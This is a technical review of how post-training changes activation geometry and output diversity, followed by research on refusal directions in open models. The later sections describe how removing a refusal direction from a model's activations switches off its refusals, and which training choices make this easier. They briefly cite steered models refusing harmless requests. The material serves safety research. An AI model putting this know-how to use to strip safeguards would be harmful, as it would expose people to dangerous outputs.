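Some researchers describe alignment training as a low-rank change, which may sound like evidence that it shrinks the activation space. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chaudhury used activation patching, replacing the base model's activations at one layer with the Instruct model's, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much the preferred answer gained in probability relative to the rejected one. Patching the middle layers had the largest effects, and only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient in a regression across the 16 layers.

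Chaudhury then broke the Instruct model's activations at layer 9 into components and patched in only the four strongest. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that alignment from preference tuning is local and low-rank.

The experiment doesn't show that training reduced the number of dimensions. The components come from the Instruct model's activations, not from the difference between the two models, and Chaudhury gives no matching figure for the base model. A few components might approximate the base model's activations equally well, especially if extreme values dominate those activations. It's also unclear how much of the variance the four components contain, because their share is about 15% in the text but the table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If they contain nearly all the variance, we should expect them to reproduce nearly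 all the effect.

The localisation result is also weak because the regression coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, meaning that a larger difference between the two models at that layer was associated with a smaller gain for the preferred answer. And Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate preference tuning.

Even a truly low-rank change can leave the spread of activations unchanged. In the simplest case, adding the same vector to every activation at a layer doesn't change the covariance there, though it may change the covariance at later layers. Such simple changes can still have large effects on behaviour. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and trained small additions to its internal states, either constant vectors or low-rank maps. With between 256 and 16,384 trained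 parameters, they got results competitive with DPO on factual answering, sentiment control and summarisation.

A rank-one change can raise the effective rank if it evens out the variances, but it lowers the effective rank if it adds variance along a direction that already has high variance. For example, if a cloud of activations has variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, adding 3 to the first lowers the effective rank from 4 to about 3.2.

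Studies of weight updates also disagree about whether the updates are low-rank, partly because they measure rank differently. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO update to Tülu 3 8B had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. They used ordinary matrix rank, which counts weak and strong directions equally. An update can have full rank even if it changes very few entries, just as the identity matrix does with only one non-zero entry per row.

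Other researchers weight directions by their strength. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with LoRA, using DPO and another reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the run they followed most closely, the effective rank of the update fell early, partly recovered and then levelled off. The strongest 16 directions accounted for most of the change in behaviour, but training only those directions didn't recover the full result. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single direction from each update recovered much of the reasoning behaviour produced by reinforcement learning. An update can therefore have nearly full rank even though a few directions account for most of its effect.

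A model's activations can narrow even if the singular values of its weight matrices stay the same. Qi and colleagues compared these singular values before and after each training stage in 12 chains, and found a cosine similarity above 0.9999 every time. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from changes in which input directions the matrices connected to which output directions. Suppose the inputs to a matrix have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions, and the matrix leaves the first direction unchanged and doubles the second. The outputs then have variances of 4 and 4, and an effective rank of 2. If training makes the matrix double the first direction and leave the second unchanged, the singular values are still 1 and 2, but the output variances become 16 and 1, and the effective rank falls to about 1.25.

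### What holds for each kind of training

| Training | Measured effect on the spread of activations | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Usually wider, but narrower in one series of specialised fine-tunings | Two measures show widening, and the figures for narrowing are doubtful |
| DPO | Wider | One training chain, measured at the last layer |
| PPO on a preference reward | Unknown | No measurement of rank before and after |
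| RLVR | Narrower in one chain | The same single chain; activations barely moved in another set of models |

The first premise is therefore false for DPO in the one model where researchers have tested it directly, and untested for RLHF with PPO. The best evidence of narrowing is for RLVR, which isn't preference tuning. Even if DPO widened a model's activations, a long enough run of RLVR afterward could leave them narrower than they were before DPO.

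## Why outputs become less varied, and how that differs from narrower activations

Post-trained language models often give nearly the same answer each time they receive the same prompt. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Preference tuning contributes to this uniformity, largely through its training objective. But outputs can become more alike while the activations behind them spread out.

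### The optimum of preference training

RLHF adjusts a model π to maximise

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the frozen starting model, and KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over the answers y that π produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. Writing out both terms and rearranging gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ] = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

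where

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term β log Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The best possible model therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum. For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

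Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that a rater prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. If two answers start out equally likely and raters prefer the first 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The optimal model is then 1.5^(1/β) times as likely to give the first answer as the second.

| β | Odds for the favoured answer | Its probability |
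|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69.2% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that, when there are two possible answers, the optimal probability of an answer y preferred by a share p of raters is proportional to π₀(y) · p^(1/β). Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to between the 10th and the 100th power. With β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Even if raters barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the optimal model uses one of them nearly every time.

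Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which may seem odd, since a larger β means a stronger penalty and more diversity. Their point is that the penalty combines two terms:

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

The entropy H(π) rewards variety, and the other term rewards answers that are likely under the starting model. Because β multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to let the model move further from its starting point also reduces variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The two explanations are compatible because maximising reward can push the model towards less variety while the usual penalty is too weak to offset that push.

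In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the training objective itself specifies a concentrated distribution, so even an algorithm that optimises it perfectly will produce uniform answers. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They also point out that when two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions do in RLVR, the exponential factors cancel and the answers keep the odds they had in the starting model. A correct but unusual solution that starts at 5 to 95 against a common one stays there, whatever the value of β.

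*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation of why outputs become less varied after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They argue that as training moves a model toward its target distribution, it concentrates on some of the outputs that are likely under that target and neglects others. This could add to the narrowing when a model doesn't reach its target, but a target that is already concentrated is enough to explain uniform answers.

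With a KL penalty, every answer that was possible at first keeps some probability, but an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the result only shows that no answer's probability falls to zero.

### A preference for typical text

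Even a perfect reward model could make answers more uniform if annotators favour conventional writing. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

plus noise, where r_true is the answer's real quality and log π₀(y) measures how typical it is under a base model. To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical answer got a higher helpfulness rating. It tended to: α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

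Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, typicality bias favours those that were already common. It raises their starting probabilities to the power γ, which has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/γ. If α equalled β, γ would be 2, and three equally good answers with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

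The measurement is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't insert 0.57 to calculate γ. Correctness is also only part of quality. Typical answers may be clearer or better organised, in which case some of the measured bias is a preference for better writing.

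### Where in post-training diversity falls

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, but real training runs stop earlier. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied what happens in practice by comparing checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, the successor to OLMo-2-7B. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR with different data. A third, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

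They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics and creative writing. A separate small model converted each final answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and they measured diversity as the average cosine distance between these vectors. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
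|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both versions that went through all three stages, SFT accounts for the largest loss of diversity. The Think model was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models, and its answers became about as narrow as that data. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Its broader data restored some of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed much of that gain.

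Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO had little effect on the Think model because little diversity was left to remove. That is plausible, but the two versions also used different preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO made the Think model's answers slightly more varied.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity even though its training had no KL penalty. Under the formula, removing the penalty should move all the probability to the answers with the highest reward, but many answers can share that reward when it depends only on passing a check. The training also probably stopped well short of the optimum. RL-Zero was much less reliable than Think, solving between 50% and 61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with Think's 93%.

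The outputs lose diversity mostly in meaning. On creative writing prompts, the Think model's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while the variety of its word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a reader who looked only at the wording could think the model had become more inventive.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the narrowing at the level of single tokens. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Differences compound with length, so halving the factor from 4 to 2 cuts the number of equally likely ten-token continuations from about a million to about a thousand. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The chat versions' branching factors were typically two to five times lower, and at the start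 of an answer the factor could fall from 12 in the base version to 1.2 in the chat version.

They also compared training stages on a story-writing task. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In a different open training pipeline, SFT lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two preference-tuning methods, and it gives no reason to expect RLHF with PPO to preserve more variety than DPO.

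Preference tuning had a larger effect on poems. Zhang and colleagues sampled continuations from the Tülu 3 70B checkpoints and found a semantic diversity of 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The size of DPO's effect depends on the task, the data and the model's state before DPO, but it usually reduces diversity.

### Losing the ability to take another view

A uniform default does little harm if users can still get something else by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, each reflecting one end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each end. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with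 RLHF on Llama 3.1.

At each checkpoint, the researchers posed new dilemmas both neutrally and with instructions to answer from each side. They counted a model as steerable on a dilemma only if it followed both instructions. This is steering by prompt, with no vector added to the activations. Under SFT, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly all neutral dilemmas within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, they also became less able to follow instructions to take the opposite side. In the DPO and RLHF runs, models trained with a weaker KL penalty lost more of this ability after the same number of steps.

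When the models failed to give the answer that matched a requested view, they usually could no longer tell which answer that was. Dierking and colleagues then took the final Llama 3.1 checkpoints, in which recognition and steerability were both near zero, and briefly trained them to identify which answer expressed which view. Both abilities rose above 90% on new dilemmas, and the models largely kept their trained default.

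The quick recovery suggests that the training made the other view hard to elicit without erasing what the model knew about it. This evidence is indirect, because the recognition questions and steering instructions were worded similarly and the model may have learned to handle that wording. The training was also deliberately one-sided and used only multiple-choice questions. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later, and some checkpoints could still argue for a view that they no longer selected from a list.

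### Models that are too varied

Post-training doesn't always leave a model with too little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares four small instruction-tuned models with people, using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. The model's collision probability divided by the human one is 1 when the model is as diverse as people, 2 when it has half as many effective choices, and less than 1 when it has too much variety.

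The models first answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were too uniform, and the fourth model's ratio was close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios were based on how similar the programs' structures were, and they ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than those of human programmers, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones.

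Further SFT on human answers corrected both errors. After about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Very small amounts of data could make the ratio worse, and one model's rose from near 1 to 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities of the model and the human population can differ by at most √KL(human‖model). If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are.

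This fits the large loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found during SFT. SFT reproduces the variety of its examples, so it produces narrow answers when the data comes from two similar models but not when it comes from thousands of people. Preference tuning is different because its target is usually narrower than the raters' own preferences. Collecting more comparisons brings the model closer to that target but doesn't broaden it.

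### Variety among good answers

Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping because it consisted of wrong answers. A base model that fails half its mathematics problems produces many different wrong answers, and training that removes them makes the outputs more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, 83.4% of the drop in diversity remained. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of coding problems and less than 10% for another, where nearly all the drop came from removing errors.

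Correct answers still became more alike on most of these tasks, where the post-trained models produced the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.6 distinct correct answers, compared with 1.7 for the base model. This also makes agreement between repeated samples weaker evidence that an answer is right.

For tasks without a correct answer, the trade-off is harder to judge. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's semantic diversity in creative writing, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept about all of the diversity, and its stories were preferred in half of its comparisons. On some tasks, preference tuning seems to reduce variety only slightly. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

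### Two remedies

The simplest remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of asking for one answer at a time. On the poem task with Tülu 3 70B after DPO, it raised diversity from 10.8% to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level.

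Human raters also judged pairs of jokes to be less similar with verbalized sampling (3.01) than with ordinary prompting (1.83), on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Most of that gain came from requesting several jokes at once, since a plain request for a list scored 2.93. Having the model state probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90 with ordinary prompting, 2.07 with a list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling.

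The evidence from Tülu 3 shows that a different prompt can recover much of the variety from the same weights. This is in tension with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes at the time of use can't fix the collapse on their own. They tested only one such change, stopping the Think model from writing out its reasoning, and it brought back almost no diversity.

Slocum and colleagues change the training instead. Their Soft Preference Learning gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate coefficients, α for entropy and β for closeness to the starting model. The optimum for two answers becomes

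π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

This α is unrelated to the typicality bias. With α = 1, the raters' preferences are no longer raised to a high power, so a 60–40 split can stay near 60–40 even when β is 0.1. Training Mistral 7B with this method on Anthropic's dialogues made its answers more varied, with less loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's stories broke down into strings of non-words. The best results came from values of α between β and 1, because α = 1 also reproduces the random errors in raters' choices.

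### How outputs can narrow while activations widen

A model produces its next token by comparing its last activation h with a fixed vector u for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token v is u_v · h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For two tokens a and b,

log( P(a) / P(b) ) = (u_a − u_b) · h

The choice between a and b therefore depends only on where h lies along one direction, u_a − u_b, while effective rank depends on how the activations for many texts vary along every direction.

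Suppose the two answers in the 60–40 example are single tokens. Perfect training at β = 0.1 raises the log-odds of the favoured answer from 0 to 10 · ln 1.5, or about 4.05, which takes its probability from 50% to 98.3%. Adding one fixed vector to every activation is enough to produce this change, and it leaves the effective rank unchanged.

Effective rank can even rise while outputs become less varied. For example, a cloud of activations might have variances of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 along five directions, with token vectors that differ from one another only along the four weaker directions. If training doubles the activations along those four, all five variances become 4, and the effective rank rises from 4 to 5. All the log-odds double as well, so a 60–40 choice becomes 69–31 and a 90–10 choice becomes 98.8–1.2. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before the last step, which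 would weaken the effect on the log-odds but not remove it, because the four directions would still have grown relative to the fifth.

The two kinds of diversity can also differ for a more basic reason, which is that researchers measure effective rank across different texts but output diversity across repeated answers to the same prompt. Before the first token of an answer, the activation is the same on every attempt, apart from tiny numerical differences, and the variety comes from random sampling. A model could have widely separated activations for a thousand prompts and still answer each prompt almost the same way every time, so it would have a high effective rank but almost no output diversity. Another model could have the same activation for every prompt and choose evenly among a thousand tokens, which would make its outputs highly varied even though its activations had no spread.

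Tülu 3 provides the closest real example. DPO roughly halved the diversity of the 70-billion-parameter model's poems, while effective rank rose during the DPO stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1. The training recipes are closely related, but the models differ in size, and none of these studies measured both quantities on the same checkpoints. The two quantities can also fall together, as they did when Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1 through RLVR, so neither can be used as a measure of the other.

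An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that outputs can narrow without training. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, and whenever it was unsure of the next token, a smaller chat model supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then fell. The design itself may cause part of the fall, since the chat model takes over where the base model is least certain. But the base model's weights never changed, so its text became more predictable even though it still converted any given text into the same activations.

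Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment guides a model towards low-entropy "subspaces" that the base model already contains. They measured token probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show that the activations occupy fewer dimensions.

Uniform answers can still affect a monitor that reads the model's own output, because repetitive text produces less varied activations. Developers who fit such a monitor on varied text from other sources could therefore misjudge which activations are normal in use.

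## Whether concentrated refusal signals are easier to steer

Experiments on small models suggest that refusals are easier to switch off when the signal behind them lies mostly along one direction. This supports the second premise for refusal, the most studied behaviour. But much of the concentration seems to come from refusals that begin with the same words, a pattern a model can learn through ordinary SFT. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, removing the refusal direction had a much larger effect after DPO than before it, even though the signal was about as concentrated at both points.

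### Who can steer a model

To remove a direction, an attacker must be able to alter the model's activations or weights, which someone who only types prompts into a hosted chatbot can't do. The threat therefore applies to models whose weights have been published, leaked or stolen. An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so resistance to steering would block only one of the available attacks.

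### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that largely controlled refusal. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With it added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.4 points.

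Later work found that different kinds of refusal can have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

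Adding any of the 11 directions still had almost the same effect. The researchers built a test set on which unsteered Gemma refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Adding any one of the directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The refusals differed mostly in style. One direction produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgements or reminders that the model isn't human.

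Directions with a cosine of 0.5 can still share a large component. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a part shared by all of them and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles. The cosine between any two directions is then the squared length of the shared part, so at a cosine of 0.5 the shared part accounts for half of each direction's squared length.

Joad and colleagues found signs of such a shared part using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small set of features was active in all kinds of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few. Removing the direction for one kind often left most refusals in a mixed test set intact, but removing a single direction computed from all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87% of them in the three models tested.

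In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can both induce and suppress it and further directions add little control. Refusals of harmful requests met this standard in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Different ways of computing the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. This may be because later layers respond to only one component of the activation, so any added vector that overlaps with that component changes the model's response. Controlling refusal with one direction therefore doesn't prove that the model represents refusal along only one direction.

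The result didn't extend to every refusal. Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse all requests, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions together couldn't reliably control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that it took substantially more directions to account for 80% of the variance in mistaken refusals of harmless requests than in refusals of harmful ones.

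### Why identical openings could concentrate the signal

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, by Andrey Labunets, traces the concentration of refusal signals to repetitive training data. Refusals in safety datasets often begin with the same token, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry". SFT then makes this token more likely after every harmful request, whether about weapons or fraud.

The effect on the last activation follows from the loss. If u_v is the fixed output vector for token v, as in the previous section, the loss on the first token falls fastest when the last activation moves along

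u_t − Σ p(v) u_v

Here t is the first token of the training refusal, and p(v) is the model's current probability for token v. The sum is the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by p(v). If every refusal begins with the same token, the push for every prompt contains the same vector u_t.

To measure how varied the openings are, we can build a matrix with one row per training example and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are the numbers of times each opening occurs. They add up to the number of examples, N. Since stable rank is the total squared size divided by the largest squared singular value,

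stable rank = N / (count of the most common opening) = 1 / (share of the most common opening)

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin the same way, and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. If one opening accounts for 60% of refusals, the stable rank is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however varied the other 40% are. So adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset where most begin with "I'm sorry" barely changes the stable rank.

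This result is exact for the training targets, but the activations could behave differently because each push also depends on the model's own predictions and on the layers between the output and the middle of the network. Labunets proves that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise or lower the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. With κ = 3, the stable rank could change ninefold at a single layer, and these factors multiply across layers. Real layers also transform each prompt differently. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect an effect but can't predict its size.

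### Varied openings in OLMo-2-1B

Labunets tested the idea on the Instruct version of OLMo-2-1B. A small training step towards refusing moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while a step towards a harmful answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. The strongest direction of these movements matched the refusal direction only partially, with an average cosine of 0.56.

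The test also measured each harmful prompt's refusal signal, which is the prompt's activation minus the average activation on harmless prompts. Across 60 harmful prompts, these signals had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, so the strongest direction accounted for at least about a third of their total squared size.

Two further tests left the model's weights fixed. In one, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals from pools of 1 to 16 openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the training gradients in the middle through final layers. The other test compared nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, chosen so that the refusals paired with them in the dataset had between 1 and 16 openings. With more openings, the refusal signals had a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction caused a smaller rise in harmful answers. The effect of this removal on the refusal rate weakened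 only slightly.

The second test may be confounded because the prompts changed along with the openings. Prompts whose refusals are worded differently may also involve a wider range of dangers, which could itself spread out the signals.

Labunets avoided this problem by fine-tuning copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Labunets compared each copy at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that refusal rates would be similar. Copies trained on more openings had refusal signals with a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when the refusal direction was removed. Because the questions were the same throughout, this is the best evidence that repetitive wording itself makes refusals easier to switch off.

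The size of the effect is less certain. When Labunets followed two copies through training, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with eight openings and 0.375 with sixteen. If these rates cover the 40 chemistry questions, the drops correspond to 22 and 15 fewer refusals. The difference of seven is only about 1.6 standard errors, and both maximum drops appeared in a short window of training.

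The tests also favoured the attacker, because they tested each refusal direction on the same prompts used to compute it. But they covered only the removal of a single direction. Spreading refusal over several directions might offer little protection against an attacker who removed more than one, and Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

### A training method that concentrated refusal by accident

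Latent adversarial training is meant to make a model robust by disturbing its activations during training in whatever way most increases the loss. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They found that it concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more.

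The study measured the differences between the model's activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. After latent adversarial training, the first two components accounted for about 74% of the variance in these differences, 54% from the first and 20% from the second. Together, the first two components accounted for 54% in the original chat model and 49% in a third version, whose training disturbed the input embeddings instead of the internal activations.

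The researchers then computed a refusal vector from each model and removed it. The table shows how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Its own vector removed | Original model's vector removed | Latent-trained model's vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained with disturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Trained with disturbed activations | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

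Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training makes a model more robust to vectors from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The increase in vulnerability over the original model is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals around 16.9% and 20.4% overlap.

The columns suggest instead that concentration may have given the attacker a better vector without making the model itself more fragile. When all three models were attacked with the same vector, the latent-trained model refused most often, but its own vector was the most effective against the other two.

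The results are also consistent with the link between stable rank and steering in OLMo-2-1B. Dividing 1 by the first component's share gives a stable rank of 1.85 for the latent-trained model, 2.02 for the original and 2.29 for the version with disturbed embeddings. Refusal rates under each model's own vector rise in the same order. But three models are too few to establish a relationship, and neither kind of adversarial training is preference tuning.

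### What changed after DPO

Labunets tested preference tuning most directly, by comparing the released checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B: the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model, a model from the first round of RLVR, and the final Instruct model. The base model refused few of the 60 harmful prompts, and removing the refusal direction made almost no difference. The four later models refused nearly all of the prompts. Removing the direction reduced refusals in the SFT model, but much more in the DPO, RLVR, and Instruct models.

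If concentration caused this change, the DPO model should have had a more concentrated refusal signal than the SFT model. But the stable ranks of the four post-trained models largely overlapped across layers, as did the lengths of their refusal directions, and the directions pointed nearly the same way. These measurements don't explain why the DPO model was easier to steer.

DPO may have changed how strongly later layers rely on the refusal direction. Suppose the SFT and DPO models both refuse a prompt about 98% of the time, which is a log-odds of 4. In the SFT model, the refusal direction contributes 2 to the log-odds and everything else contributes 2. Removing the direction leaves 2, so the model still refuses 88% of the time. In the DPO model, the direction contributes 6 and everything else contributes −2, perhaps because the preference data reward helpful answers. Removing the direction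 leaves −2, so the model refuses 12% of the time. This difference could arise even if the refusal signals had the same length and stable rank in both models.

This explanation is untested. The checkpoints also differ in training data and training length, and Labunets warns that the comparison can't show which stage caused the change. But the SFT and DPO models can use the same chat template, so the comparison avoids the template mismatch that dominated the effective rank estimates in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026).

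Other evidence suggests that the direction exists before preference tuning. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in four model families, a refusal vector computed after SFT could still steer the models after further training. This held for DPO and every other method tested except one that itself applied steering during training. Six of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied were Qwen and Yi models, which their developers had aligned by fine-tuning without preference optimisation. These six also had a single direction that controlled refusal.

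DPO could still concentrate refusal if the preference data were repetitive. *MetaSteer* (2026) applies the log-odds formula from the previous section to DPO, at the first token where two answers differ. If every preferred answer begins with "I" and every rejected one with "Sure", all the pairs push the last activation in the same direction, which is the output vector for "I" minus the output vector for "Sure".

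We can extend the earlier calculation to this case. Suppose all output vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, every pair counts equally, and all the refusals open alike while the rejected answers have m equally common openings. The difference vectors then have a stable rank of 2m/(m + 1), which is 1 when m is 1 and stays below 2 however large m becomes. The same limit applies if the refusals vary but the rejected answers all open alike, so varied refusals might help less under DPO than under SFT unless the rejected answers vary too. Labunets's derivation covers only SFT, and no published experiment seems to vary the openings in DPO data.

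On the available evidence, SFT is enough to create the refusal direction, and repetitive refusals make it more dominant. Preference tuning may make the model depend more on this existing direction, but the evidence for that so far comes from only one model's checkpoints.

### Supervised, reasoning and preference training compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include written reasoning about whether a request is harmful, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

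In all three model families, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based SFT. Switching to preference pairs therefore changed the direction less than adding reasoning did.

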